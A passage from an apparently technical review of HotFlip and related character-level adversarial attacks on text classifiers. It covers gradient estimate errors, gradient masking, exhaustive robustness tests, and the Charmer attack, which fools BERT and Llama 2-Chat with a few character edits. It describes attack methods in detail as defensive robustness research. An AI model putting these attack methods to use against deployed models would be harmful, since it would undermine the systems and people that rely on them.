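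Greedy search would make the same mistake even if it ran the model on every flip instead of using the gradient, so part of the shortfall comes from the search rather than the estimate. A beam search of width three would keep C after the first step and could then find D. But a 200-character text has 13,800 possible flips, and a beam of width 10 keeps fewer than one in a thousand of them.

An attack's rules also affect which interactions matter. A limit of one edit per word, as in the beam-search test and the translation attack, would exclude both A with B and C with D, though edits to different words can still interact. The news classifier's inner adversary had no such limit. *TextGrad* (2022), which proposes a different gradient-based attack, makes the related criticism that HotFlip does not optimise which positions to change.

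### Estimated and true increases in loss

Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimate on their undefended German translation model. For each test sentence, they flipped one character in every word, choosing the flip with the highest estimated increase in loss, and compared the sum of the estimates with the true increase. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 means the two rankings of the sentences are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The estimates also varied less than the true increases, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the bias of the linear approximation.

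The narrower spread is an error of the first kind and does not affect the ranking by itself. The correlation is more informative about the second kind, and Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude from it that the estimate is good enough for ranking edits. That is probably true on average, but an attacker wants the most damaging flips, and an estimate with a moderate overall correlation can rank those quite poorly.

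Suppose the estimated and true increases in loss for 13,800 single flips had this correlation and both followed a normal distribution. The estimate would rank two randomly chosen flips correctly about 72% of the time. The flip with the highest estimate would typically be among the most harmful 1%, but around 100 other flips would do more damage. On average, the increase in loss from the chosen flip would be about 63% of the way from that of an average flip to that of the worst one. In practice, the increases are unlikely to follow a normal distribution, and the gap between the chosen flip and the worst one could be wider if a few flips do exceptional damage.

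The correlation of 0.61 may also be wrong for single flips within one text, because each data point is a whole sentence. Longer sentences have more flips, so their estimated and true increases both tend to be larger. This alone produces some correlation, which would make 0.61 too high. Interactions among the flips in a sentence have the opposite effect, because they add errors that a single flip doesn't have. The comparison also included only top-scored flips, so it could not detect harmful flips with low estimates, which are the ones HotFlip misses.

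The timing test on 100 short news texts is better evidence that the gradient estimate misses damaging flips. The exact search fooled the classifier with a single flip on 59 texts, and the gradient-based search failed to find such a flip on 25 of those (42%). With swaps, which offer far fewer options, choosing at random worked slightly better than using the gradient in German and Czech.

### Newer measurements on RNA, DNA and tokens

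Some of the most thorough checks of the gradient estimate come from biology, where models process sequences written in a four-letter alphabet. A sequence of length $n$ has only $3n$ single substitutions, so researchers can run the model on all of them. Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, did this for networks that predict whether an RNA molecule codes for a protein, then compared the exact effects with gradient estimates.

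The accuracy of the estimates varied greatly between networks. One network had learned only to classify the molecules, and another had also learned to predict the start of the resulting protein. The least accurate gradient method on the first network was still more accurate than the best one on the second. The second network was the better classifier, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.961 against 0.911. It had also learned rules that depend heavily on single letters, such as the effect of a mutation that ends the protein early. It makes sense that such rules are hard to predict from a local slope, because a substitution either creates a stop signal or it doesn't.

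Valencia and Hendrix got better estimates by averaging gradients at several points along a path, which approximates the integral above. Their path leads from the original sequence toward a single repeated letter, so that one set of gradients covers substitutions at all positions. The method worked best when the path covered only the first tenth of the distance for the first network and the first quarter for the second. They estimate that testing every substitution would have taken 7 to 22 times as long on their training set. The same idea might improve HotFlip's estimates, but it would require several backward passes per text instead of one.

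Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) are more positive about the plain first-order estimate in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*. In their tests on DNA models, estimated effects differed from exact effects no more than exact effects differed between separately trained models, across architectures and training settings. This is a sensible standard for a biologist, because an approximation error hardly matters if two equally good models disagree about a mutation by the same amount.

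An attacker needs a stricter standard because the aim is to fool one particular model. Separately trained models can disagree a lot. When Valencia and Hendrix retrained the same network from different random starts, the median correlation between the exact effects was about 0.9 for the best type of network and about 0.3 for the worst. An estimate could therefore agree with a model as well as a retrained copy does and still be a poor guide to that model's worst flip.

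There are far more possible replacements for a token than for a character. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) studied searches for short texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Like the retrieval attack, the search it examined uses HotFlip's estimate only to shortlist replacement tokens, but this search then tests a random sample of the shortlist.

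They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones improved the text. A token near the top of this shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they included some exceptionally good replacements.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew replacements from the language model's own predictions, without using the gradient. Many of these replacements improved the text despite poor estimates. Among those that helped, the ones with the worst estimates were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which suggests that the estimate is biased against certain kinds of token and not merely noisy.

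Cardoso and colleagues also found that runs starting from the same text, and differing only in the random sampling of candidates, reached different final activations. The median range was 0.20 on a scale where 1 is the strongest activation found in a large text collection. They conclude that greedy selection often gets stuck in local optima, much as in the "racket" example. They were maximising one internal feature rather than a classifier's loss, so the exact figures probably don't carry over to character flips.

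### How far one flip moves a word

The change from "local" to "loral", which the news classifier represents much like "moral", is one of several such cases. Ebrahimi and colleagues took the output of the classifier's highway layer as a word's representation and looked up the nearest words after a single edit:

| Original | After one edit | Nearest words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alps | llps | lips, laps, legs, slips |
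| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

One letter can have such an effect because each filter is six characters wide, about the length of a typical word, so a flip can change the output of all 1,000 filters. Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggest that character-level models fill their representation space more densely than word-level ones, because every possible string gets its own point. A small change in a word's representation is then more likely to move it close to some other word.

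The HotFlip estimate for this flip depends only on the slope at "local". If the rest of the network responded linearly, that slope would predict the effect exactly, however far the word moved. But the recurrent layers that follow are nonlinear, so their response near "local" may be a bad guide to their response near "moral".

These examples are not typical of all edits, since Ebrahimi and colleagues chose cases where the original word was no longer among the edited word's five nearest neighbours. They don't report how often that happens.

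### When training spoils the gradient

So far, the errors have come from the shape of an ordinary network. Adversarial training can make them worse, because the model being trained also supplies the gradient that its attacker uses. If $A_\theta(x)$ is the altered text, which now depends on the model's parameters, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, A_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

There are two ways to make this small. The model can learn to classify altered inputs correctly, or it can change its gradients so that the attack finds only harmless alterations. In the second case,

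$$L(\theta, A_\theta(x), y) \;\ll\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

and the model is still easy to fool. Researchers call this gradient masking. It requires no intent or special mechanism, because ordinary training follows whatever change in the parameters lowers the loss.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, demonstrated this on image classifiers trained with a one-step attack, which moves all pixels at once along a single gradient. They compared two versions of the Inception v3 network on 10,000 ImageNet test images:

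| Attack | Error after ordinary training | Error after one-step adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The second network is almost fully robust to the attack used in training, but adding a random step before the gradient step raises its error to 64.8%. An attack computed on another network also does more damage than one computed on this network's own gradients, which should not happen if those gradients were informative. For this network, a random first step even works better than a gradient step, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that its local gradients are worse than random directions.

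The gradients grew in average size from 0.10 to 0.17 but pointed in less useful directions. Before adversarial training, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss an iterative attack could reach, but afterward it achieved only 7%. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks, which is further evidence that training had weakened the attack itself.

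Tramèr and colleagues reduced the masking by adding perturbations computed on fixed, previously trained networks, whose gradients the model in training cannot change. This raised the 7% to between 13% and 18% and improved robustness to attacks transferred from other models. Iterative attacks using the network's own gradients still worked about as well as before.

Later work on images found that masking can begin suddenly. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that one-step and iterative attacks raise the loss by similar amounts early in training but by different amounts later, as the loss becomes sharply curved around the training images. *SORA* (2026) describes a more extreme form, called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under iterative attacks falls to 0% within a few passes through the data while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. *Time-Efficient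 Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early warning sign. Shortly before the collapse, a few of the "adversarial" images begin to lower the loss instead of raising it.

Researchers have found several remedies, including random starting points, adaptive step sizes and penalties on curvature, but the plain one-step attack remains unreliable. In a control experiment from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), training with this attack collapsed on one of three random seeds, despite a random start and an added penalty.

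### Masking in character-level models

Nobody seems to have tested whether training on HotFlip's flips masks gradients in a character-level model, but the conditions favour masking. The one-shot attack relies on a single gradient at the original text. That gradient describes how the loss changes as one character is blended into another, but training never uses such blends. Training can therefore change the gradient without changing the model's prediction for any real text.

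There is also reason to expect less masking than in images. The one-shot attack on news items flips 20% of the characters, which probably does some damage even when the flips are badly chosen. To make its training loss small, the classifier therefore has to learn to handle heavily misspelled text as well as misdirect the flips.

If masking did occur, it would probably affect the two sets of HotFlip results differently. The news classifier was tested with a beam search, which from its second flip onward uses gradients at texts where the inner adversary never computed them. Masking around the original text might therefore do little more than make the search choose a bad first flip. The defended translation models faced only the one-shot attack at the original sentence, where masking would have its full effect, so their BLEU scores under attack are less trustworthy than the classifier results.

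Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the translation model's loss on gradient-selected edits falls during training. They take this to mean that the model is becoming more resilient, but the loss would also fall if the attack were getting weaker.

The closest evidence from text comes from defensive distillation, which trains one network on the output probabilities of another and is known to mask gradients in image classifiers. *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that distillation made text classifiers only slightly more robust, and suggested that other defences based on gradient masking may also fail for text. But the attack in that study used the gradient only to decide which words were important, so it could tolerate a distorted gradient. HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the replacement character,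 so distortion would probably weaken it more.

A more direct test would measure how well the estimates predict true losses before and after adversarial training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes this kind of linearisation error as a measure of gradient masking. It notes that a model can become less linear, and so harder for one-step attacks to fool, without becoming more robust. Testing the news classifier this way would mean running it on about 13,800 altered versions of each text. At the speed of the exact search in the timing test, 100 texts would take a little over an hour, or somewhat more because AG News items are longer than the texts in that test.

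## What checking every permitted flip reveals

HotFlip training does protect classifiers against character edits, but HotFlip's own attack is a poor measure of how much. When researchers tried every permitted edit, the trained classifiers were far more fragile on film reviews than they had appeared under that attack. On news items, trying every edit showed a larger benefit from training than the attack had.

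Exhaustive testing uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort its results, but it takes a great deal of computing.

### The cost of trying every edit

Huang and colleagues allowed only one neighbouring key per character, so a text has one variant for each choice of characters to flip. The table gives the number of variants, including the original text, for the longest text in each test set. The three-flip figure for AG News comes from counting the possible choices of characters, because Huang and colleagues found that testing more than two flips there took too much computation.

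| Longest test text | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, 205 characters that can change | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, 721 characters that can change | 722 | 260,282 | about 62 million |

With three flips, doubling the length of a text multiplies the number of variants by about eight, so a few long texts take up much of the computing time. Robust texts also take the longest to check, because the test can stop at the first wrong prediction but has to run through every variant if there isn't one.

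Limiting each character to one neighbouring key matters even more than limiting the number of flips. If each of the 205 characters could change to any of 69 others, the three-flip count would rise from 1.4 million to about 465 billion.

Faster hardware has raised the limit only a little. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tried every one-character insertion, deletion and replacement, using all the characters that occur in the dataset. This produced up to 33,742 variants of an SST text and 85,686 of an AG News text. On a modern graphics processor, checking each text took 2 to 4 seconds for SST, 15 to 29 seconds for AG News and 16 to 20 minutes for a dataset of long news articles. With two edits, the check ran out of time on all of these datasets.

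### Keyboard flips on film reviews and news

Huang and colleagues trained one classifier normally, one on random permitted flips and one on flips chosen by HotFlip. Training for the last two gave equal weight to the original and altered texts, with up to three characters altered per text. The tests allowed up to three flips per text on SST and two on AG News. All figures are percentages of test texts.

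| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exhaustive accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, random flips | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| SST, HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| AG News, ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, random flips | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| AG News, HotFlip | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |

After HotFlip training on SST, accuracy under the HotFlip attack is within about four points of clean accuracy, but exhaustive accuracy is only 25.8%. For 49.1% of the test texts, there is a permitted edit that would change the prediction and that HotFlip doesn't find. Because SST has only two labels, a program that always answered "positive" would have an exhaustive accuracy of about 50%.

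One of the flips that HotFlip missed changes "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times", which turned a correct negative prediction positive. Running the model on the sentence's 26 single flips would have found it. In another missed example, "choose your reaction" became "choose tour reaction". (The original HotFlip rule against producing vocabulary words would have excluded "tour", but not "sern".)

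On AG News, the attack understates the benefit of training. Accuracy under HotFlip rises by 10.1 points and exhaustive accuracy by 16.5.

Training on random flips raises exhaustive accuracy by 3.4 points on SST and 6.9 on AG News, compared with 15.5 and 16.5 for HotFlip training. This gap is better evidence for selecting flips by gradient than any result under attack, because misleading gradients alone can't raise a model's exhaustive accuracy.

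### Adding swaps, deletions and insertions

In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) ran a similar comparison with more types of edit. They combined keyboard flips with swaps of neighbouring letters, deletions, or insertions of a neighbouring key. Their networks had a single convolutional layer, like those of Huang and colleagues.

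The exhaustive test used different edit limits on each dataset to keep the computation feasible. On SST, the attacker could make one edit of each type anywhere in the text. On AG News, the attacker could make two of each type, but only in the first 35 characters for swaps and the first 30 for deletions and insertions. Without such limits, by the paper's calculation, four deletions and one keyboard flip in a 300-character text give about 20 billion variants.

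Each cell in the table gives accuracy under HotFlip followed by exhaustive accuracy.

| Dataset and edits | Ordinary training | Random edits | HotFlip training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST, swap and flip | 36.5 / 23.0 | 47.1 / 28.2 | 63.9 / 34.8 |
| SST, deletion and flip | 50.7 / 25.8 | 56.4 / 29.3 | 67.1 / 38.0 |
| SST, insertion and flip | 51.0 / 24.4 | 57.0 / 33.8 | 70.4 / 33.4 |
| AG News, swaps and flips | 71.5 / 60.1 | 75.7 / 68.2 | 85.7 / 84.9 |
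| AG News, deletions and flips | 79.0 / 62.5 | 81.3 / 69.4 | 84.9 / 82.7 |
| AG News, insertions and flips | 79.1 / 59.0 | 81.2 / 69.7 | 85.9 / 82.6 |

The pattern is the same as in the earlier study. On AG News, HotFlip training leaves few texts that a permitted edit can break. On SST, at most 38% of texts are robust after training, even though accuracy under attack is 64% to 70%.

HotFlip training's weakest result is for insertions on SST. It beats training on random edits by 13.4 points when accuracy is measured under the attack, but the two differ by only 0.4 points when every permitted insertion is checked, which is well within chance on a test set of 1,821 texts. In the other five rows, HotFlip training gave higher exhaustive accuracy than random edits.

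It also lowered clean accuracy, by 0.7 to 1.7 points on AG News and from 77.0% to 71.4% for the swaps-and-flips classifier on SST. The other two SST classifiers lost less than a point, so the large drop may partly reflect an unlucky training run.

### How training changes the gap

The gap between accuracy under attack and exhaustive accuracy is the share of test texts on which HotFlip misses a harmful edit. HotFlip training widens this gap on SST in both studies and narrows it on AG News.

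The last two columns of the table show how often the attack finds a harmful edit when one exists. On SST in the 2019 study, before HotFlip training, the model classified 79.8 − 10.3 = 69.5% of the test set correctly but would have misclassified those texts after some permitted edit. HotFlip found such an edit for 79.8 − 36.5 = 43.3% of the test set, or 62% of the vulnerable texts.

| Study, dataset and edits | Gap before | Gap after | Breakable texts found before | Breakable texts found after |
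| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, SST, flips | 26.2 | 49.1 | 62% | 8% |
| 2020, SST, swap and flip | 13.5 | 29.1 | 75% | 20% |
| 2020, SST, deletion and flip | 24.9 | 29.1 | 51% | 25% |
| 2020, SST, insertion and flip | 26.6 | 37.0 | 49% | 13% |
| 2019, AG News, flips | 10.3 | 3.9 | 58% | 56% |
| 2020, AG News, swaps and flips | 11.4 | 0.8 | 58% | 53% |
| 2020, AG News, deletions and flips | 16.5 | 2.2 | 34% | 29% |
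| 2020, AG News, insertions and flips | 20.1 | 3.3 | 29% | 21% |

After training on AG News, very few texts were still breakable. HotFlip found about the same share of them as before, or slightly less, so it had not become a better test. On SST, more than a third of the test texts stayed breakable, and HotFlip lost most of its ability to find the flips that broke them.

In the 2019 study, HotFlip still found 64% of the breakable SST texts when the model had been trained on random flips. The drop to 8% must therefore come from training against HotFlip itself, rather than from training on misspelled text in general.

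There are two likely causes. The classifier may have learned to withstand the flips HotFlip tends to select while remaining vulnerable to others, or training may have masked its gradients. Exhaustive accuracy alone can't distinguish between these, but one could also attack the trained classifier with flips chosen using the ordinary classifier's gradients. If these did more damage than flips chosen using its own gradients, that would suggest masking, as a similar result did for the image classifiers studied by Tramèr and colleagues.

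An attack need not miss this many texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer, an attack that tests candidate edits on the model instead of relying on the gradient. On AG News, their most accurate classifiers scored 62.20% under Charmer and 62.07% when tested on every permitted edit, and the SST figures were just as close. This was an easier test, because the attacker could make only one edit and the classifiers were trained to limit how much an edit could change their output. But the result suggests that much of the gap comes from the gradient estimate.

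### A classifier that training made more fragile

In the character-level studies, exhaustive accuracy at least rose after HotFlip training, but this does not always happen. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni tested recurrent networks against edits to whole words in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021). An attacker could delete common words such as "the", repeat a word or replace one with a synonym, making up to two edits of each of two types.

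One network was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes text both forward and backward. With deletions and repetitions on SST, HotFlip training raised its accuracy under HotFlip from 72.5% to 79.1% but lowered its exhaustive accuracy from 65.5% to 55.7%. A developer who used the attack to choose between the two models would have picked the less robust one. Training on random edits gave 75.0% accuracy under HotFlip, lower than HotFlip training did, but the highest exhaustive accuracy of the three models, at 68.6%.

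Across three network types and three combinations of edits, the gap widened in six cases and narrowed in the three that used Tree-LSTMs. These networks process a sentence along its grammatical structure, and in this study they predicted five levels of sentiment instead of two. The edits changed words, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for character flips, but they show that it can also widen in networks other than convolutional ones.

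### Why film reviews and news items differ

The two datasets differ in several ways, and neither study isolates the effect of each difference. Text length is probably the most important one. In the samples that Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested, SST texts averaged about 100 characters and AG News texts about 240. A flip affects only the filter windows that contain it. In the 2019 study, three flips could change up to 15 of about 100 windows in a typical SST text, while two flips could change up to 20 of about 240 in a typical AG News text.

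Abad Rocamora and colleagues found some direct evidence that longer texts are harder to attack. On AG News, the texts that withstood every single-character edit averaged 248 characters, compared with 221 for the rest. On SST, the averages were 110 and 93. The researchers suggest that changing one character usually alters the meaning of a longer text less. However, the texts that failed may include some that the classifier got wrong without any edit. Such errors were common, since clean accuracy was only 75% on AG News and 70% on SST.

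The task could matter as well as text length, because the sentiment of a short review can depend on a single word. Results on IMDB, which contains much longer film reviews, suggest that length matters even when the task stays the same. With one edit allowed, classifiers on IMDB kept 77% to 90% of their clean accuracy under exhaustive testing, while those on SST kept 62% to 70%. None of these classifiers had HotFlip training, so the results are evidence about robustness in general and only indirect evidence about the gap.

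Huang and colleagues emphasise the size of the edit space. When they replaced words with synonyms on SST, which gives at most 5,136 variants, the gap after HotFlip training was 2.2 points, compared with 49.1 for character flips. Size probably does affect the gap, because a larger space contains more harmful edits that the attack can miss.

It does not explain why the gap widens on one dataset and narrows on the other. In the 2020 study, the edit space was larger on AG News. Two swaps and two flips within 35 characters give roughly 250,000 variants, while one swap and one flip in a typical SST text give about 10,000. Even with synonyms, the gap on SST grew slightly, from 1.5 to 2.2 points.

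Restricting the attack to the first 30 or 35 characters probably makes the 2020 results on AG News look better. One item begins "ky. company wins grant to study peptides", and the attacker could not change anything after "pep". The rest of the text stays intact and often repeats the topic. The network could also learn to give little weight to the opening, because its pooling layer averages over only ten positions at a time and later layers still receive information about where a pattern occurs. A classifier that ignored the first 35 characters would be perfectly robust to these edits and might lose little clean accuracy.

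But Huang and colleagues allowed flips anywhere in the text, and the gap on AG News still shrank from 10.3 to 3.9 points. The restriction may therefore explain why the gap nearly vanished in the 2020 study, but not why it narrowed in both. In the 2019 study, the gap may have narrowed partly because all the classifiers trained with up to three flips, so the AG News test with two flips was milder than the training, while the SST test was not.

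Short texts alone do not explain the low exhaustive accuracy on SST. In the 2019 study, a classifier trained with guaranteed bounds on the worst case reached 73.1% on the same exhaustive test. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of the task by training topic classifiers on news headlines alone and sentiment classifiers on long reviews, with the same edit rules and budget for both.

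### Larger budgets and deeper networks

These exhaustive results all come from edit sets far smaller than the one in the original HotFlip experiment, where the attacker could flip up to 20 characters in a text of 200. With 69 alternatives per character, that allows about $10^{64}$ variants, ignoring the vocabulary rule and the limit of one flip per word. That is too many to check, so the exhaustive accuracy of the news classifier trained by Ebrahimi and colleagues could be anywhere from zero to 28.3%, its accuracy under attack.

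The good results on AG News therefore don't imply a small gap under a larger budget. An attacker who can change one character in ten can reach almost every word that reveals the topic, so news items lose much of the advantage of their length. Accuracy under attack can also be misleading as the budget grows, since it may level off only because the attack has stopped finding better edits. In the synonym experiments by Huang and colleagues, it levelled off at larger budgets while the exhaustive test kept finding new errors.

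The character-level networks were also very shallow, and those in the two HotFlip studies used average pooling. The gap could well be larger in the original news classifier, where max pooling can keep the gradient from revealing harmful flips.

None of the four papers ran an exhaustive test on a Transformer, partly because three of them also develop methods for proving robustness without trying every edit, and the fourth combines such a method with search. Those methods depend on the network's structure and are harder to use in deep models, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues say tokenizers are another obstacle. Exhaustive testing avoids both problems because it needs only the model's predictions. Checking a short sentence for up to three keyboard flips takes a few thousand predictions, which is practical even for a fairly large model.

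## Training against stronger searches and against guaranteed bounds

Replacing HotFlip with a search that misses fewer harmful edits makes film-review classifiers considerably more robust, so HotFlip's weak search is probably a large part of why training with it falls short. Another method needs no search because it trains the model to lower an upper bound on the loss that holds for every permitted edit. For keyboard flips, this method gives by far the best exhaustive accuracy on film reviews, but so far it works only for small networks and simple kinds of edit.

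### Trying every edit during training

The experiment on HotFlip training for news items changed both the search and the number of flips between training and testing, so it couldn't show which change mattered. The 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues includes a comparison that varies only the search. On SST, the attacker could make one keyboard flip plus one swap, deletion or insertion. The researchers trained two versions of each classifier, both with a guaranteed bound to cover the keyboard flip. To find the other edit during training, they used HotFlip for one version and tried every possible swap, deletion or insertion for the other.

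Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip and exhaustive accuracy, in percent:

| Edits on SST | HotFlip in training | Every edit in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap and flip | 73.6 / 54.8 / 35.2 | 70.2 / 57.1 / 48.7 |
| Deletion and flip | 75.3 / 58.2 / 32.9 | 72.5 / 62.5 / 44.8 |
| Insertion and flip | 72.4 / 66.3 / 44.7 | 71.6 / 65.0 / 55.2 |

Training with the better search raises exhaustive accuracy by 10.5 to 13.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Testing these classifiers only with HotFlip would mostly miss the improvement, because accuracy under that attack rises by at most 4.3 points and falls slightly for insertions.

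The 48.7% in the first row may be a misprint. The paper gives the gain over ordinary training as 15.7 points, but ordinary training scored 23.0%, so an accuracy of 48.7% would be a gain of 25.7. The averages in the paper's text also fit a gain of 15.7. If that gain is right, the true accuracy is 38.7%, and the better search added only 3.5 points for swaps. The other two rows are consistent and show the same effect.

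Even the better classifiers are not very robust. Only one of the six beats the roughly 50% that a program would score by always giving the same answer.

On AG News, trying every edit during training added only 0.4 to 1.0 points, because training with HotFlip had already left few texts that a permitted edit could make the model misclassify. A stronger search during training is therefore most useful where HotFlip misses many edits that cause errors.

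This approach needs a small set of possible edits. A text of 100 characters has 99 possible swaps, so trying them all for every training text takes a lot of computation but is possible. With two swaps there are almost 5,000 combinations, and the number grows with the square of the text's length. Zhang and colleagues suggest going back to HotFlip when the set is too large.

### Charmer, a search without gradients

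*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Charmer, a compromise between estimating the effect of every edit and measuring it. The attack measures the loss after each edit it tests, but tests only edits at the most promising places in the text.

To treat all edits alike, Charmer inserts an empty slot before and after every character. The word "cat" becomes "_c_a_t_", with seven places. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a filled one is a deletion, and changing a letter is a flip. An attack on a sentence then goes as follows:

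1. Put a space in each place in turn, run the model and record the loss. If the place already holds a space, delete it instead.
2. Keep the 20 places where this raised the loss most.
3. At each of these places, try every character in the alphabet, as well as leaving the place empty.
4. Keep the single edit with the highest true loss.
5. If the model still gives the right answer, repeat from step 1 on the edited text until the edit budget runs out.

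The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label. It is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so with more than two labels it indicates errors more reliably than the usual loss.

A 100-character text has 201 places to edit, and with an alphabet of 70 there are about 14,000 different single edits. Charmer uses the space test to choose which places to search, so it needs about 1,600 runs of the model rather than one for each edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried searching between 1 and 70 places on a sentiment classifier and found little benefit beyond 20. Choosing the places by the space test worked much better than choosing them at random and took only about a quarter of a second longer.

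Charmer can still miss harmful edits. It could overlook a letter that barely matters when replaced by a space but matters more when replaced by another letter. Charmer also makes its edits greedily, so, like HotFlip, it would have trouble with a pair of flips that do harm only together, such as those that turn "racket" into "market". The greedy approach isn't a problem when only one edit is allowed, which is one reason Charmer came so close to exhaustive accuracy in the one-edit tests on small convolutional networks.

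### Why HotFlip's character gradients don't work with subword models

Charmer's other advantage is that it works on models that read subword tokens. HotFlip needs a derivative of the loss for each character at each position, and a subword model doesn't have one. Its computation can be written as

$$f(S) = \hat f\big(G(S)\,T\big)$$

where $G$ is the tokenizer, which turns the text $S$ into a sequence of tokens, $T$ is the table of token embeddings and $\hat f$ is the rest of the network. The backward pass gives a gradient for the token embeddings but stops there, because the tokenizer is a set of rules for cutting up strings. It has no output for a blend of "a" and "b".

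The gradient with respect to the token embeddings can rank token replacements, as several recent attacks do. But most tokens differ from the original in many letters, and a flip inside a word often changes the number of tokens. If "technology" is one token and "technolowy" is three, the flip also shifts every later token by two positions, and the gradient at the original text has no entries for the extra positions. Charmer avoids these problems because it only runs the full model on the edited text.

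This lets Charmer attack much larger models than those in the HotFlip experiments. BERT is a Transformer from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. With a budget of ten edits, Charmer fooled a BERT sentiment classifier on every SST text the classifier had labeled correctly, using 1.47 edits on average. On AG News, with a budget of 20, it succeeded on 98.5% of the texts with 3.7 edits on average. A faster version that tests only one place per edit succeeded on 95.5% of SST texts against Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023.

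### Training BERT against Charmer

To train BERT against Charmer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used an objective called TRADES, which other researchers had developed for image classifiers in 2019. HotFlip training averages the loss on the original text and the loss on the altered text, both measured against the correct label. TRADES keeps the first of these terms, but it compares the prediction on the altered text with the prediction on the original:

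$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's probability for each label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are equal. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability matters compared with clean accuracy.

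Suppose a sentiment model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original text and 0.6 on the altered one. The loss on the original is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$, and the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.23$$

The model could remove the divergence by giving 0.6 on both texts, but the loss on the original would then rise to 0.51. With $\beta = 1$, this would raise the total from 0.33 to 0.51, so the model does better by becoming more confident on the altered text. With $\beta = 6$, the total would fall from 1.46 to 0.51, which makes lower confidence on clean text worthwhile. A high weight can therefore reduce clean accuracy.

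The researchers trained BERT on SST for one pass through the data, with one edit per text, and repeated this from five random starting points. For comparison, they trained it with TextGrad, which replaces whole words or tokens. They tested the models with Charmer, again limited to one edit, and with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. The third column shows accuracy under Charmer's attack, calculated from its success rate.

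| Training | Clean accuracy | Charmer success rate | Accuracy under Charmer | TextFooler success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 33.3% | 95.16% |
| Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 69.5% | 95.17% |
| TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 26.4% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits doubled accuracy under the character attack but did not improve it under word replacements. Training on word replacements helped only against word replacements, and it reduced clean accuracy more. It makes sense that so little carried over, because a model can learn that "terrihle" probably means "terrible" without learning anything about synonyms.

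The lower clean accuracy may be partly due to differences in training length and settings, because the ordinary model appears to be a publicly available BERT classifier that other people had trained.

Charmer was used for both training and testing. Using the same attack for both was a serious problem for the translation models trained with HotFlip, but it is probably less serious here. Charmer measures the true loss of each edit it tries, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Training could still make the space test a worse guide to the places where other characters do harm. Trying all of the roughly 14,000 single edits on a sample of the test texts would show whether it did, and would take only about nine times as long as the attack.

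The small edit budget is a bigger limitation. Against ordinary BERT, Charmer succeeded on 64% of the texts with one edit and on all of them with up to ten. The defended model could also do much worse against two or three edits than against one.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend adversarial training over defences that correct or simplify spelling before text reaches the model. They tested one defence that maps similar spellings to the same code. An attack against it that followed restrictions from earlier work, such as changing only lowercase letters and leaving the first and last letter of each word alone, succeeded on 0.96% of texts. When the attack could also use other characters, its success rate rose to 98.09%.

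This is good evidence that the earlier restrictions made the defence look much stronger than it was, but it isn't strong evidence that adversarial training is better. The attacks on the spelling defences appear to have allowed up to ten edits, while those on the adversarially trained BERT allowed only one.

### A cheaper search for CLIP's text encoder

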